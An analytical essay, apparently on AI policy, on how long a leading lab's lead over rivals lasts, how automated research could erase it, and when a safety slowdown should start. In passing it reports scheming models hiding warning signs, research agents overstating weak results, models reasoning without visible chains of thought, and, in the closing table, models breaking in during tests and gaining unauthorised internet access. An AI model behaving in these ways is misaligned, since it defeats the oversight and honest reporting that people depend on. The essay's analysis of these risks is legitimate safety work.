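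Theft of a model's weights would immediately end a lab's lead on that model. The best-known leak, which was not the work of a rival, happened in March 2023, when the weights of Meta's LLaMA appeared online about a week after the company announced the model. Meta had shared them only with approved researchers. Labs guard their frontier models far more closely, but RAND's warning about the most capable state hackers applies to those models too. A thief would still need the chips to run the model, and the people and methods to build the next one.

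### Against the leads that advocates assume

The roadmap for a safe handover assumes a lead of one to twelve months over the nearest rival of any nationality. Public evidence suggests that today's leader is near the bottom of that range. Only GPT-4 has led the index for a year since 2023. A lab with a two-month lead that set aside Greenblatt's one month for its AI systems would have one month left for everything before handover.

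Amodei and Anthropic hoped for a lead of one to two years over China. Since 2023 the measured gap has averaged a little over six months and has reached that range only at its widest, 14 months. The nine-month gap that Tom's Hardware describes as possible would still be three months short of a year.

If American labs slowed down together, and all of them kept to it, they could spend their lead over China, which is about seven months by Epoch's averages. The leading lab acting alone could spend only its own lead of two or three months. This is a strong reason to prefer a joint slowdown.

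The people who would have to use such a lead may not believe they have it. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Evaluations had put Chinese models behind throughout the previous year, yet people still described China as catching up or even winning. Some feared that China had a secret advantage that benchmarks miss, and others pointed to Chinese strengths that have little to do with frontier AI. Qian worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI. If no measured gap is ever large enough, a longer lead would not make Washington more willing to slow down.

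## How fast automated research could erase a lead

The gaps between today's labs show how long followers took to catch up when everyone did research in much the same way. A leader that slows down for safety while its rival automates research may have far less time. How much less depends on how much faster the rival does research.

### The catch-up time

Suppose the leader is *L* progress-months ahead and works at a research pace of *a*, while the follower works at a faster pace of *b*. In each calendar month the follower makes *b* progress-months and the leader makes *a*, so the gap shrinks by the difference. The follower draws level after *T* calendar months, where

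*T* = *L* / (*b* − *a*).

The table applies this to a lead of six progress-months. In the last column, the leader's papers, products or former staff give the follower a third of what it lacks, so it has four progress-months left to cover.

| Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Time to close the gap | Time if a third of the gap leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (stopped) | 1 | 6 months | 4 months |
| 0 (stopped) | rises evenly from 1 to 3 | 3.3 months | 2.2 months |
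| 1.5 | 5 | 1.7 months | 1.1 months |
| 1.5 | 10 | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |

A pace of 1.5 represents a lab where people still direct the research with substantial help from AI. In the second row, the follower speeds up as its own models improve, so its pace is 1 + *x*/3 once it has covered *x* of the six progress-months. Adding up the time for each small step gives 3 ln 3, or about 3.3 months. This is longer than the three months it would take at a steady pace of two, because the follower spends more of its time in the slow early part.

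Today's leading company is two or three months ahead. If a rival progressed at five times today's pace, the company could keep humans directing its research at 1.5 times today's pace for about three weeks before losing its lead. To do so for five months, it would need a lead equal to 17.5 months of progress at today's pace.

When the two paces are close, a small error in estimating the rival's pace greatly changes how long the lead lasts. If the leader moves at 1.5 progress-months per month, a follower moving at two needs a year to close a gap of six progress-months, and a follower moving at three needs four months. A leader that planned for the slower follower but faced the faster one would lose its lead eight months earlier than expected. If the follower moves at five and the leader resumes a month after the follower draws level, the leader restarts 3.5 progress-months behind.

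The formula ignores differences in what each lab is good at. It also ignores that progress comes in steps, because a lab that has found a better algorithm still has to train a model with it. The follower may therefore appear to be months behind until the day a training run ends. The formula takes the two paces as given, so its answer is only as accurate as the estimate of how fast a lab could go once AI did its research.

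### Where the high paces come from

Nobody has yet seen a lab work at five or ten times the normal pace. Such figures come from forecasts, and the best known are in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), written for that scenario, estimates how much AI would speed up improvements in software, meaning algorithms and data, if computing power stayed fixed. It estimates that an AI that could do the best human coder's work, only faster and more cheaply, would make software progress five times as fast. The multiplier rises to 25 for an AI that could also choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researcher, to 250 for one vastly better than any human researcher, and to 2,000 for one vastly better than people at every cognitive task.

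Overall research would speed up by less than these multipliers, because about half of current AI progress comes from using more computing power to train models, and better researchers would not speed up that half. A software multiplier of five therefore gives about three times the current pace (2.5 from software plus 0.5 from computing power), and a multiplier of 25 gives about 13 times. If the leader were moving at 1.5 times the current pace, a follower with superhuman coders would close a six-month gap in four months, and one with superhuman researchers would close it in 16 days.

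Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated a fivefold speedup in research by assuming that AI would write code about 100 times faster, but that researchers would still have to wait for experiments and discuss the results. Because coding would be so fast, a lab could give most of its chips to one urgent project at a time, which they guessed would speed up research by 1.5 to 3 times. It could also run smaller experiments, catch bugs before they wasted a run, and test more things at once. They lowered the estimate slightly because copies of one model share blind spots. Multiplying these factors gave 5.8, which they rounded down.

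For the superhuman researcher, the same method of multiplying separate gains gave a speedup of 417 times, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought too high. They relied instead on informal surveys. They imagined a lab whose staff worked 30 times as fast with the same chips, leaving a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of work. Six AI safety researchers had said that having a tenth of their usual computing power would cut their speed to about 60%. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that researchers at frontier labs would slow to 40% with a tenth of their computing power and to 22% with a thirtieth. Working 30 times as fast at 22% efficiency gives a speedup of about seven times. They raised this to 26 after adjusting for the number of AI researchers, their quality and their lack of variety.

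A third method, which started from interviews with five current or former employees of frontier labs, gave 24. Both methods include the same 2.5-fold gain from making every researcher as good as the best one, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The 2.5 figure came from a survey of eight of the forecasters' friends. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a warning that the forecast depends heavily on intuition.

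The largest multipliers have drawn the most criticism. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* gives an example of what a 2,500-fold speed-up might take. The AI systems would have to choose experiments ten times better, learn five times as much from each, avoid the bugs that waste half of them, and run each on a twenty-fifth of the computing power. Any one of these would be remarkable. But a 13-fold speed-up already leaves the leader about two weeks, so it matters little whether the multiplier ever reaches 2,000.

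### Whether the pace would keep rising

A follower could also speed up as it goes, if each improvement in its AI helps it find the next one sooner. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden have modelled this for the research organisation Forethought. They use a number, usually written *r*, for how many times software doubles in quality when the total research effort behind it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that better software supplies proportionally more research effort. If *r* is above one, each doubling in software quality takes less time than the last, about 11% less when *r* is 1.2 and 29% less when it is 2. If *r* is below one, ideas get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them, and progress slows.

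Kokotajlo and Lifland report that Davidson's estimate fell from 2 in 2022 to 1.2 by 2025, whereas theirs was 4. Davidson mainly measured how much less computing power newer algorithms need to match an older model. Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that this undercounts the gains from reaching abilities that older methods could hardly have reached with any amount of computing power. Davidson doubles his figure to allow for such gains, but they thought this was too little. He gave a 50% chance that full automation would produce three years of ordinary progress in one year. That average pace is far slower than the later stages of *AI 2027*, but a rival moving at three times the ordinary pace would close a six-month gap in four months if the leader were moving at 1.5 times.

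The forecasters have since moved towards the slower view. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), they added the computing power that experiments need and corrected an earlier failure to allow properly for diminishing returns. In the old model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before if only the AI's judgement about which experiments to run improves.

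If the first doubling takes three months, five doublings would take a little over eight months under the old assumption and about 22 under the new one. The forecasters are very unsure which is right. In 38% of their simulations, successive doublings still get faster, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*.

In 2026 the AI Futures Project slowed the model's projected progress again by simulating the training run a lab must complete before it benefits from better software. One of the forecasters also worried about research steps that nobody has thought to model, so in a quarter of his simulations he set a minimum of six months between the automation of coding and AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. A leader can't count on such delays, but they make it less likely that a rival would close a gap of six progress-months in days.

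### What the evidence from 2026 shows

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without growth in staff or chips. They multiply three effects: how strongly algorithms respond to research effort, research effort to more capable AI, and capability to better algorithms. If the product is above one, the acceleration sustains itself.

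They set the first effect at one, because algorithms and the resources that labs put into research have both grown about threefold a year. For the third, they used Epoch's index of capabilities, which rises by roughly 6.5 points when effective computing power grows 2.7-fold. The second effect then has to be at least 1/6.5, meaning each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

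No lab publishes how much researchers' productivity rises with each point a model gains in score, so the figure is a rough estimate. When Anthropic released its programming tool Claude Code alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff estimated a speed-up of about four times. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have required staff to become more than nine times as productive.

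This is some evidence against a runaway acceleration so far, but the inputs are uncertain. The threefold growth in algorithms comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the first stage of building a model. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process. If everything else stays the same, that figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9%. But Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their gains. Kokotajlo puts the current speed-up in coding at about twofold, which works out to 4% a point, below both thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising.

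A rival can catch up with a leader that has slowed down by moving faster than it, even without runaway acceleration. If AI doubled the rival's pace once and never helped any further, the rival would still close a gap of six progress-months on a stopped leader in three months. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), research can go quickly without feeding on itself, and it can begin to feed on itself before any speed-up is visible. A leader watching for signs of runaway acceleration could therefore miss the rival that overtakes it.

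Cunningham and colleagues think temporary bursts of progress are very likely, because AI will help with some parts of training more than others. Suppose two steps each use half of a training run's computing power, and AI nearly eliminates the computing power needed for one of them. The run then needs about half as much computing power, but progress stalls until AI can improve the other step. In recent years, the computing power used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithms have improved about threefold a year, so effective computing power has grown 12- to 15-fold a year. At that rate, one such halving is worth a little over three months of progress, about as much as the leading company's current lead.

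### Whether AI can do the research unaided

Rivals would pull far ahead of a human-directed lab only if they could do without human direction. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could do so on the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and access to the web, where it couldn't look up the findings because they weren't online. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded what it wrote as they would a conference submission.

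The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas closely resembled the original authors'. But both papers were clearly rejected, with overall scores of two and one out of six. The agents tested their ideas on small, hand-made datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Each gave up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never changed course after that. They finished with more than half the money for model use unspent. When automated reviewers pointed out flaws in the design, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

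Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. The newest model Kirgis and colleagues tested was GPT-5.6 Sol, and several stronger ones have come out since. Still, the result fits the kind of AI that *AI 2027* placed at a multiplier of five, with people choosing the experiments and machines carrying them out. A lab that sacked its researchers and let these agents run the programme would have produced a lot of competent code to investigate poorly chosen questions.

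AI does much better when a computer can score the work. The agents in Anthropic's experiment on weak supervision easily beat two human researchers, and Kirgis and colleagues list other agents that beat people at training a small language model as fast as possible. Anthropic has also compared its models with human researchers on individual research decisions. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Making one good decision is easier than running a six-day project, which involves many such decisions and requires noticing when an earlier one was wrong.

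It is hard to tell from the labs' own measures of automation how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic rates Claude as leading 26% of its research and development work. If that share took no time and the rest went at its old speed, the work as a whole would go only about 35% faster. AI speeds up the rest too, but the rating doesn't measure by how much. OpenAI announced in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this contribution is missing from OpenAI's 81 pages of safety documentation for the model. In September OpenAI claimed to have built an "automated research intern", which still works under human direction.

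Forecasters have mostly thought that a large speed-up is possible but unlikely in the next few years. In a pilot study that the evaluation organisation METR published in August 2025, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave 8%. Those answers are more than a year old. Kokotajlo's more recent estimates imply that AI will make coding 20 times as fast in a little under two years. He expects that a lab would then rather lose its human programmers than its AI.

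### How far computing power would hold a rival back

Adding a million automated researchers doesn't give a lab more chips, and experiments already use most of the chips it has. Epoch AI estimates, in a figure cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that 90% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other runs that never became a product. If extra labour can't make up for a shortage of experiments, *b* will stop rising soon after AI takes over the coding. Researchers have tried to measure how well labour can substitute for experiments, but the results are inconclusive.

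Better algorithms may also be of limited use without bigger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, find that pretraining algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some of the apparent progress in software may therefore come from learning how to use more chips. In the extreme case, a lab that stopped adding chips would eventually stop making progress, however clever its AI researchers were.

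Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that a good researcher gets more out of each experiment. An AI that picked experiments twice as informative would double progress with the same number of experiments, so the share of time that experiments take doesn't set a ceiling on the speedup. They think skill at choosing experiments could rise far above the best human level. Their evidence is again mostly the same small survey of friends, who estimated that a lab staffed entirely by its best researchers would progress about six times as fast as one staffed by its median researchers, with the same chips.

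Scarce computing power should slow some rivals more than others. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a lab with a tenth of the chips would move at 40% of the speed. On that guess, if a rival with as many chips as the leader made five months of progress per month, a rival with a tenth as many would make two. Against a leader making 1.5, the slower rival would need a year to close a gap of six progress-months, and the faster one about seven weeks. The real slowdown might be larger, since the guess concerned human researchers, and chips would be the main constraint on a lab with almost unlimited labour. This slowdown helps an American leader against a Chinese lab short of chips, but not against a domestic rival with just as many. If computing power limited every lab to three months of progress per month, a leader making 1.5 would lose its six-month lead in four months.

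### Whether the follower has automated researchers yet

A rival that trails the leader also trails in building AI that can do research. Suppose the leader has just trained the first model that can run research at five progress-months per month, and its rival is six progress-months short of having one. If the leader keeps its people in charge and continues at 1.5 while the rival continues at one, the rival needs six months to train its own. By then the leader is nine progress-months ahead of it. The rival then speeds up to five and draws level after about another two and a half months. Catching up takes about eight and a half months in total, compared with 1.7 if the rival had automated researchers from the start.

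Racing ahead can make a lead look bigger without making it last longer. Suppose two labs are a month apart and progressing at the same pace. The leader automates its research and works five times faster for a month, while the follower reaches the point where the leader began. The leader is now ahead by five months of progress at the old pace, instead of one. But the follower can automate too, and at five times the old pace it will cover that distance in a month. If the leader stops, its lead will last one month, as it would have before it automated.

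So the short times in the table apply when the follower can automate its research before it has caught up. The follower could buy access to any research model that the leader sells, unless the leader refuses to sell to it, much as Kirgis and colleagues ran their agents on a model that Anthropic sells. It could also steal the model, or train one that is good at improving algorithms and mediocre at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may well get good first at work that can be checked, such as improving algorithms. In that case, a lab could trail on general tests while having research agents as good as the leader's.

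A leader can close the first of these routes by keeping its best research model to itself, but it then gives up the revenue and outside scrutiny that come with a release.

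## How long a slowdown would have to be, and when to start it

A leader that knows roughly how fast a rival could catch up still has to decide how much time its safety work needs. Proposals range from a few months to a decade or more, and almost all are the judgement of one person or a small group. Bostrom (2026) calculated the figures in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, but he assumed the rates of safety progress behind them.

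| Proposal | Length | What the time is for |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap for Plan C | most of a lead of 1–12 months | making an AI system trustworthy enough for a handover |
| Aschenbrenner | about 6 months | getting more assurance about safety during an intelligence explosion |
| Bostrom | none to 6.3 years, often 4–16 months | studying the finished system before deploying it widely |
| Amodei in 2026 | "an extra year or two" | advancing alignment before building more capable models |
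| Greenblatt's Plan B | 1–3 years | safety work while the US government holds rivals back |
| Plan A | about a decade | learning gradually, with AI's help, whether AI can be trusted |
| Plan S | no fixed end | avoiding superintelligence until people have much better methods |

The shortest figures reflect how much time a lab would have more than how much it would need, and Kokotajlo doubts that three months would be enough.

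### What more time would buy

People who disagree about how long a slowdown should be usually disagree about how the chance that AI turns out aligned depends on the time gained before developers go ahead. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy would put the chance high from the start, so extra years would add little. Someone who agrees with Soares that researchers would converge on wrong answers would put it low even with more time. A long slowdown looks most valuable to people between these positions, who think researchers can solve the problem but not quickly.

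Supporters of Plan A have tried to survey the thinkers they most respect about the shape of this curve. One of them expected a lead of years or decades to bring a substantial gain over no lead. They do not seem to have published any results, and a survey could only collect more judgements.

Lifland's estimates for the AI Futures Project's plans give a rough version of the curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. Going from Plan D to Plan C adds about five weeks and 15 percentage points. The next five months add five points, the following year adds another five, and the three and a half years after that add 22. But the plans differ in more than time, so these figures don't isolate the value of a single month. The first 15 points probably come mostly from having a leader who is willing to make sacrifices for safety, and Plan A adds openness and inspections as well as years.

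Another approach is to estimate how much work remains. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 essay, compares progress on alignment with progress on other hard problems after similar effort, and gives a pessimistic answer to whether researchers will finish in time. This method requires a guess about how hard the whole problem is, and people who draw different curves disagree about that too.

How much of a slowdown's benefit comes early matters when a short slowdown is easy to get and a long one is not. Suppose the chance of success is 25% with no slowdown. A government can arrange six months for certain, or hold out for a three-year agreement with a one-in-four chance of getting it and no slowdown if the talks fail. If six months would raise the chance of success to 40% and three years to 50%, holding out gives only about 31%, so the government should take the six months. If six months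 would raise it only to 28% and three years to 60%, holding out gives about 34%, so the government should hold out.

### Who runs the slowdown

Some people think that who runs a pause matters more than how long it lasts. For a government-ordered pause late in development, they would prefer one year under an expert in controlling untrusted AI to three years under the average head of an AI lab. They expect AI to do most of the safety research. If labs gave more than half their resources to safety, and AI could speed up the work more than tenfold, progress would depend mainly on the capability of the models that managers trusted with it and on how well people understood the models' findings. On this view, safety research could go more than ten times as fast under good management as under bad, while making a pause ten times longer would take immense diplomatic effort.

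Their own illustration shows that length still matters. One model speeds up work tenfold, with a 0.2% chance of catastrophe for each year of use. Its successor speeds up work twentyfold at 1% a year, and the next model fortyfold at 5%. The strongest model would do 40 years' worth of research in one year, at a 5% risk. The weakest would take four years to do the same research, but the risk would total only about 0.8%, so a longer pause would cut the risk to about a sixth.

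The case for patience is even stronger if AI speeds up safety research less than other research, as Greenblatt and Larsen expect. By their formula, the three models would speed up safety research by factors of about four, six and nine. A one-year pause with the strongest model would produce a little over twice as much safety work as one with the weakest, at 25 times the risk.

People would do little of the day-to-day research in such a pause, but they would decide which model to trust, how to interpret ambiguous evidence about it and which of its results to act on. According to the argument, these decisions account for much of the tenfold difference between good and bad managers. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to get this kind of judgement wrong, and a manager can't safely leave it to a model that might be scheming. Even people who put management first accept that a longer pause gives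 managers more time to understand their situation.

A lab spending its own lead can't choose who runs the pause, because its existing managers will. The argument is more useful to a government, which could make better management a condition of letting labs continue.

Others reject the argument because they expect catastrophe as soon as any fixed-length pause ends. In their view, a three-year pause is worth three times as much as a one-year pause, however good the managers are, because everyone lives two years longer.

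### The case for starting late

Like Greenblatt and Larsen, supporters of a surgical pause would start late, because researchers learn more from stronger models. Politics may also favor waiting, because if governments and the public will tolerate only a few months of pause, using them now would leave none for later. And if an early pause ended without any sign of danger, people might be less willing to support another.

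Bostrom's paper puts the case for a late start into a mathematical model. He takes a person-affecting standpoint, which counts the interests of people alive today and leaves out future generations. From this standpoint waiting has a large cost. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that superintelligence might cure. Suppose the average person has 40 years left, but would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching immediately increases life expectancy when

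(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. If safety work reduces the risk over time, it may be better to wait. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the present yearly death rate (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work halves the risk every year, *r* is about 0.69 and the best moment comes when the risk reaches 3.4%. Starting from 20%, that takes 2.6 years.

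A more detailed version allows for safety research going faster once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists but before anyone deploys it widely. Researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help them. In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that. The best pause then depends on the risk at the start:

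| Risk when AGI arrives | Best pause |
|---|---|
| 1% | none |
| 5% | 3.6 months |
| 20% or 50% | 1.3 years |
| 80% or more | 6.3 years |

If the starting risk is 20%, the first month of work lowers it by about two percentage points, while about 0.2% of the population dies. By the start of the second stage, a month of work lowers the risk by about a third of a point, which is still worth the wait. After 1.3 years, a month lowers it by less than a twentieth of a point, and waiting loses more lives than it saves.

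The leading company's present lead of two or three months is shorter than even the first stage. On these figures, using all of it would cut a 20% risk to about 15% or 16%. A 3.6-month slowdown before AGI, when Bostrom assumes that safety work reduces risk by only 5% or 10% a year, would remove less than one percentage point, compared with six after AGI. This assumed difference is the main reason his model favours a late start. He has plausible reasons for expecting a burst of progress once researchers have the real system, but no measurements.

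He sums up the result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that it is best to reach AGI quickly and then be prepared to slow down before deploying it fully. In many of his scenarios, getting to AGI faster would also be better for people alive today, because they would reach the period of fast safety progress sooner.

Someone who also counts future generations would accept a much longer delay, because extinction would prevent all those future lives. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be best on that view if they reduced the risk of extinction. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic worried that people would quote the paper as a general argument for going faster. Bostrom replied that he would not, all things considered, endorse the person-affecting standpoint on its own, but thought its implications worth working out. If better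 medicine cut death rates to 1 in 1,400 a year without superintelligence, the best pause for a starting risk of 50% would also rise, from 1.3 years to 6.3.

Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Regulators might demand paperwork that slows useful products without reducing the danger. Research might move to less careful companies or countries, or into military programmes if the rules exempted national security. A temporary ban might become permanent. He thinks a leader that uses its lead to pause would avoid many of these problems, because it needs no enforcement agency and has to stop pausing when a competitor catches up. But he thinks, as he did in 2016, that close competition leaves little room for such a pause.

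### The case for starting early

People who want a pause as soon as possible doubt that anyone could stop at the right moment. Before a pause could begin, governments would have to win public support, work out how to track chips, and negotiate, perhaps more than once, and AI would keep improving in the meantime.

A company can act faster than a government, but it still needs time to stop. Suppose a lab needs two months to confirm a warning, agree on what to do and wind down its training runs. If research advances one progress-month per calendar month, the lab would overshoot its intended stopping point by two progress-months, and at five times that pace it would overshoot by ten. The faster research goes, the earlier the lab has to begin stopping. Automation therefore makes a late stop harder to time, even though it makes late safety work more productive.

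Supporters of an early pause also dispute that a pause uses up political will. They think much of the public dislikes AI but believes nobody can stop it, and that one successful pause would show otherwise and leave governments with the systems needed for another. Doubters point to the COVID-19 pandemic, when restrictions gave governments experience but also left many people opposed to such measures. An early pause that let China catch up, or did little to reduce immediate risk, might discredit the idea of pausing. Others reply that a sufficiently frightened government could order its own labs to stop within days and settle the details later. That would require a clear warning sign, and a scheming model would have reason to hide one.

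This dispute matters less for a company acting alone. Even if public support for a pause grows with practice, a company can't get back any month of its lead that it uses. A lab might still rehearse with a two-week halt, to test whether it could stop its training runs and move staff to safety work. That would use up a sixth to a quarter of a lead of two or three months.

Another option is to end an early pause when a condition is met, however long that takes. *We're not ready* favors a worldwide pause that starts immediately and ends only when it is clear how to go further. The pause would also cover important new algorithms and the chips most useful for large training runs, so fewer of either would pile up. The essay is less sure about partial pauses. A company can also set a condition for resuming, but if a rival catches up before the work is finished, the company may have to give up either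 the condition or its lead.

### Recognising the right moment

METR has tried to track how close AI is to automating research. Its best-known measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview had already reached 16 hours.

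Estimates below that limit also depend on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a change of tasks and testing software that raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered the estimates for two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%. Horizons were doubling about every 131 days on the new measure, so a 55% rise equals nearly three months of progress, about as long as the leading company's lead.

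The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent very different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Progressing from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A lab that extended the early trend could expect AI to manage longer tasks sooner than it will.

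METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The results, published on 20 November, are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model would need this sort of judgement to take over research, so the abilities that matter most for the roadmap's pause point are among the hardest to measure.

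Some abilities have also arrived years ahead of forecasts. One is the length of task a model can do without writing out its reasoning, which matters because people monitor models partly by reading that reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts this at probably 15 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's model. The estimate is rough because Astra completes nearly all the available tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 by the end of the decade.

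Outsiders may also miss a threshold because the strongest models are unreleased. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though people still controlled the research. At that pace, Anthropic made as much progress during the investigation as it would previously have made in nearly five months.

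One threshold in Anthropic's policy is a doubling of the speed of progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic has probably crossed it already. The confidence interval leaves room for doubt. But METR's investigators had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz adds that someone judging only by Anthropic's public models could reasonably have concluded that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump at Mythos.

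In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that forecasts based on benchmarks make the danger look closer than it is, because real work is messier than test tasks. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend implies. If he is right, a lab that slowed down now might use up its lead studying models well short of the dangerous stage. But Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, and METR's investigation covered only Anthropic. Some companies could be closer than others to the point where they ought to slow down.

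## Whether leading labs slow down when they are ahead

Every plan for spending a lead needs a leader that is willing to slow down. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each competitor pursues only its own interests. The leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is, and hardly any when a rival is close behind.

### A model of the race

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

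A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams can see one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. The leader then chooses

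*s* = Δ / *e*,

or full precautions if Δ is larger than *e*. The formula follows from the second team's options. To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s* × (1 − *e*). Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as *s* is no higher than Δ / *e*, so the leader can be that careful and still win.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The second team could win by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.2, but a 20% chance of succeeding itself is worth no more to it than a 40% chance that the leader succeeds, which it values half as much. If the lead grew to 0.5, the leader could take full precautions. If the lead stayed at 0.2 and the enmity rose to 1, the chance of disaster would be 80%.

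In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, disaster is generally more likely when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. By the model's formulas, two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities of up to 2 both take full precautions if neither knows its own capability or its rival's. The chance of disaster is 33% if each knows only its own capability, and about 42% if each knows both. A team that can see a rival just behind it has a strong reason to skimp on precautions. The model has exceptions when enmity is low and precautions matter more than capability, but in general it suggests that public rankings of labs do harm.

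Later work suggests the opposite. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. In the model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep holding back. Armstrong's teams choose their safety levels once, but firms that compete over time can respond to each other. A firm that can't see its rival's progress can't tell whether the rival is holding back too.

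People seem to behave somewhat as Armstrong and colleagues assumed. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and were more likely to choose unsafe development when they fell behind. A lab that uses up its entire lead would face the same temptation. But the game was simplified and left out the staff, customers and investors that real labs have to consider.

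### What the labs held back in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed enough about 2026 to compare six occasions on which one of them held something back.

| Lab and time | What it held back | For how long | What prompted it | Was it ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | changes to its training environments | about a month | faults in its own training | probably, with an unreleased model |
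| OpenAI, July–August | some training of its latest models | two weeks, and longer for its largest run | the attack on Hugging Face and a new model's hacking ability | about level |
| Anthropic, August | higher-risk training | several weeks | break-ins by its models during tests | about level |
| OpenAI, September | training of its most capable models | 11 days | a model's unauthorised internet access | yes, narrowly |
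| OpenAI, from September | the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | shelved | unauthorised behaviour by the model | yes, narrowly |
| Anthropic, from November | the first stage of training its next model | at least six weeks | no incident | yes |

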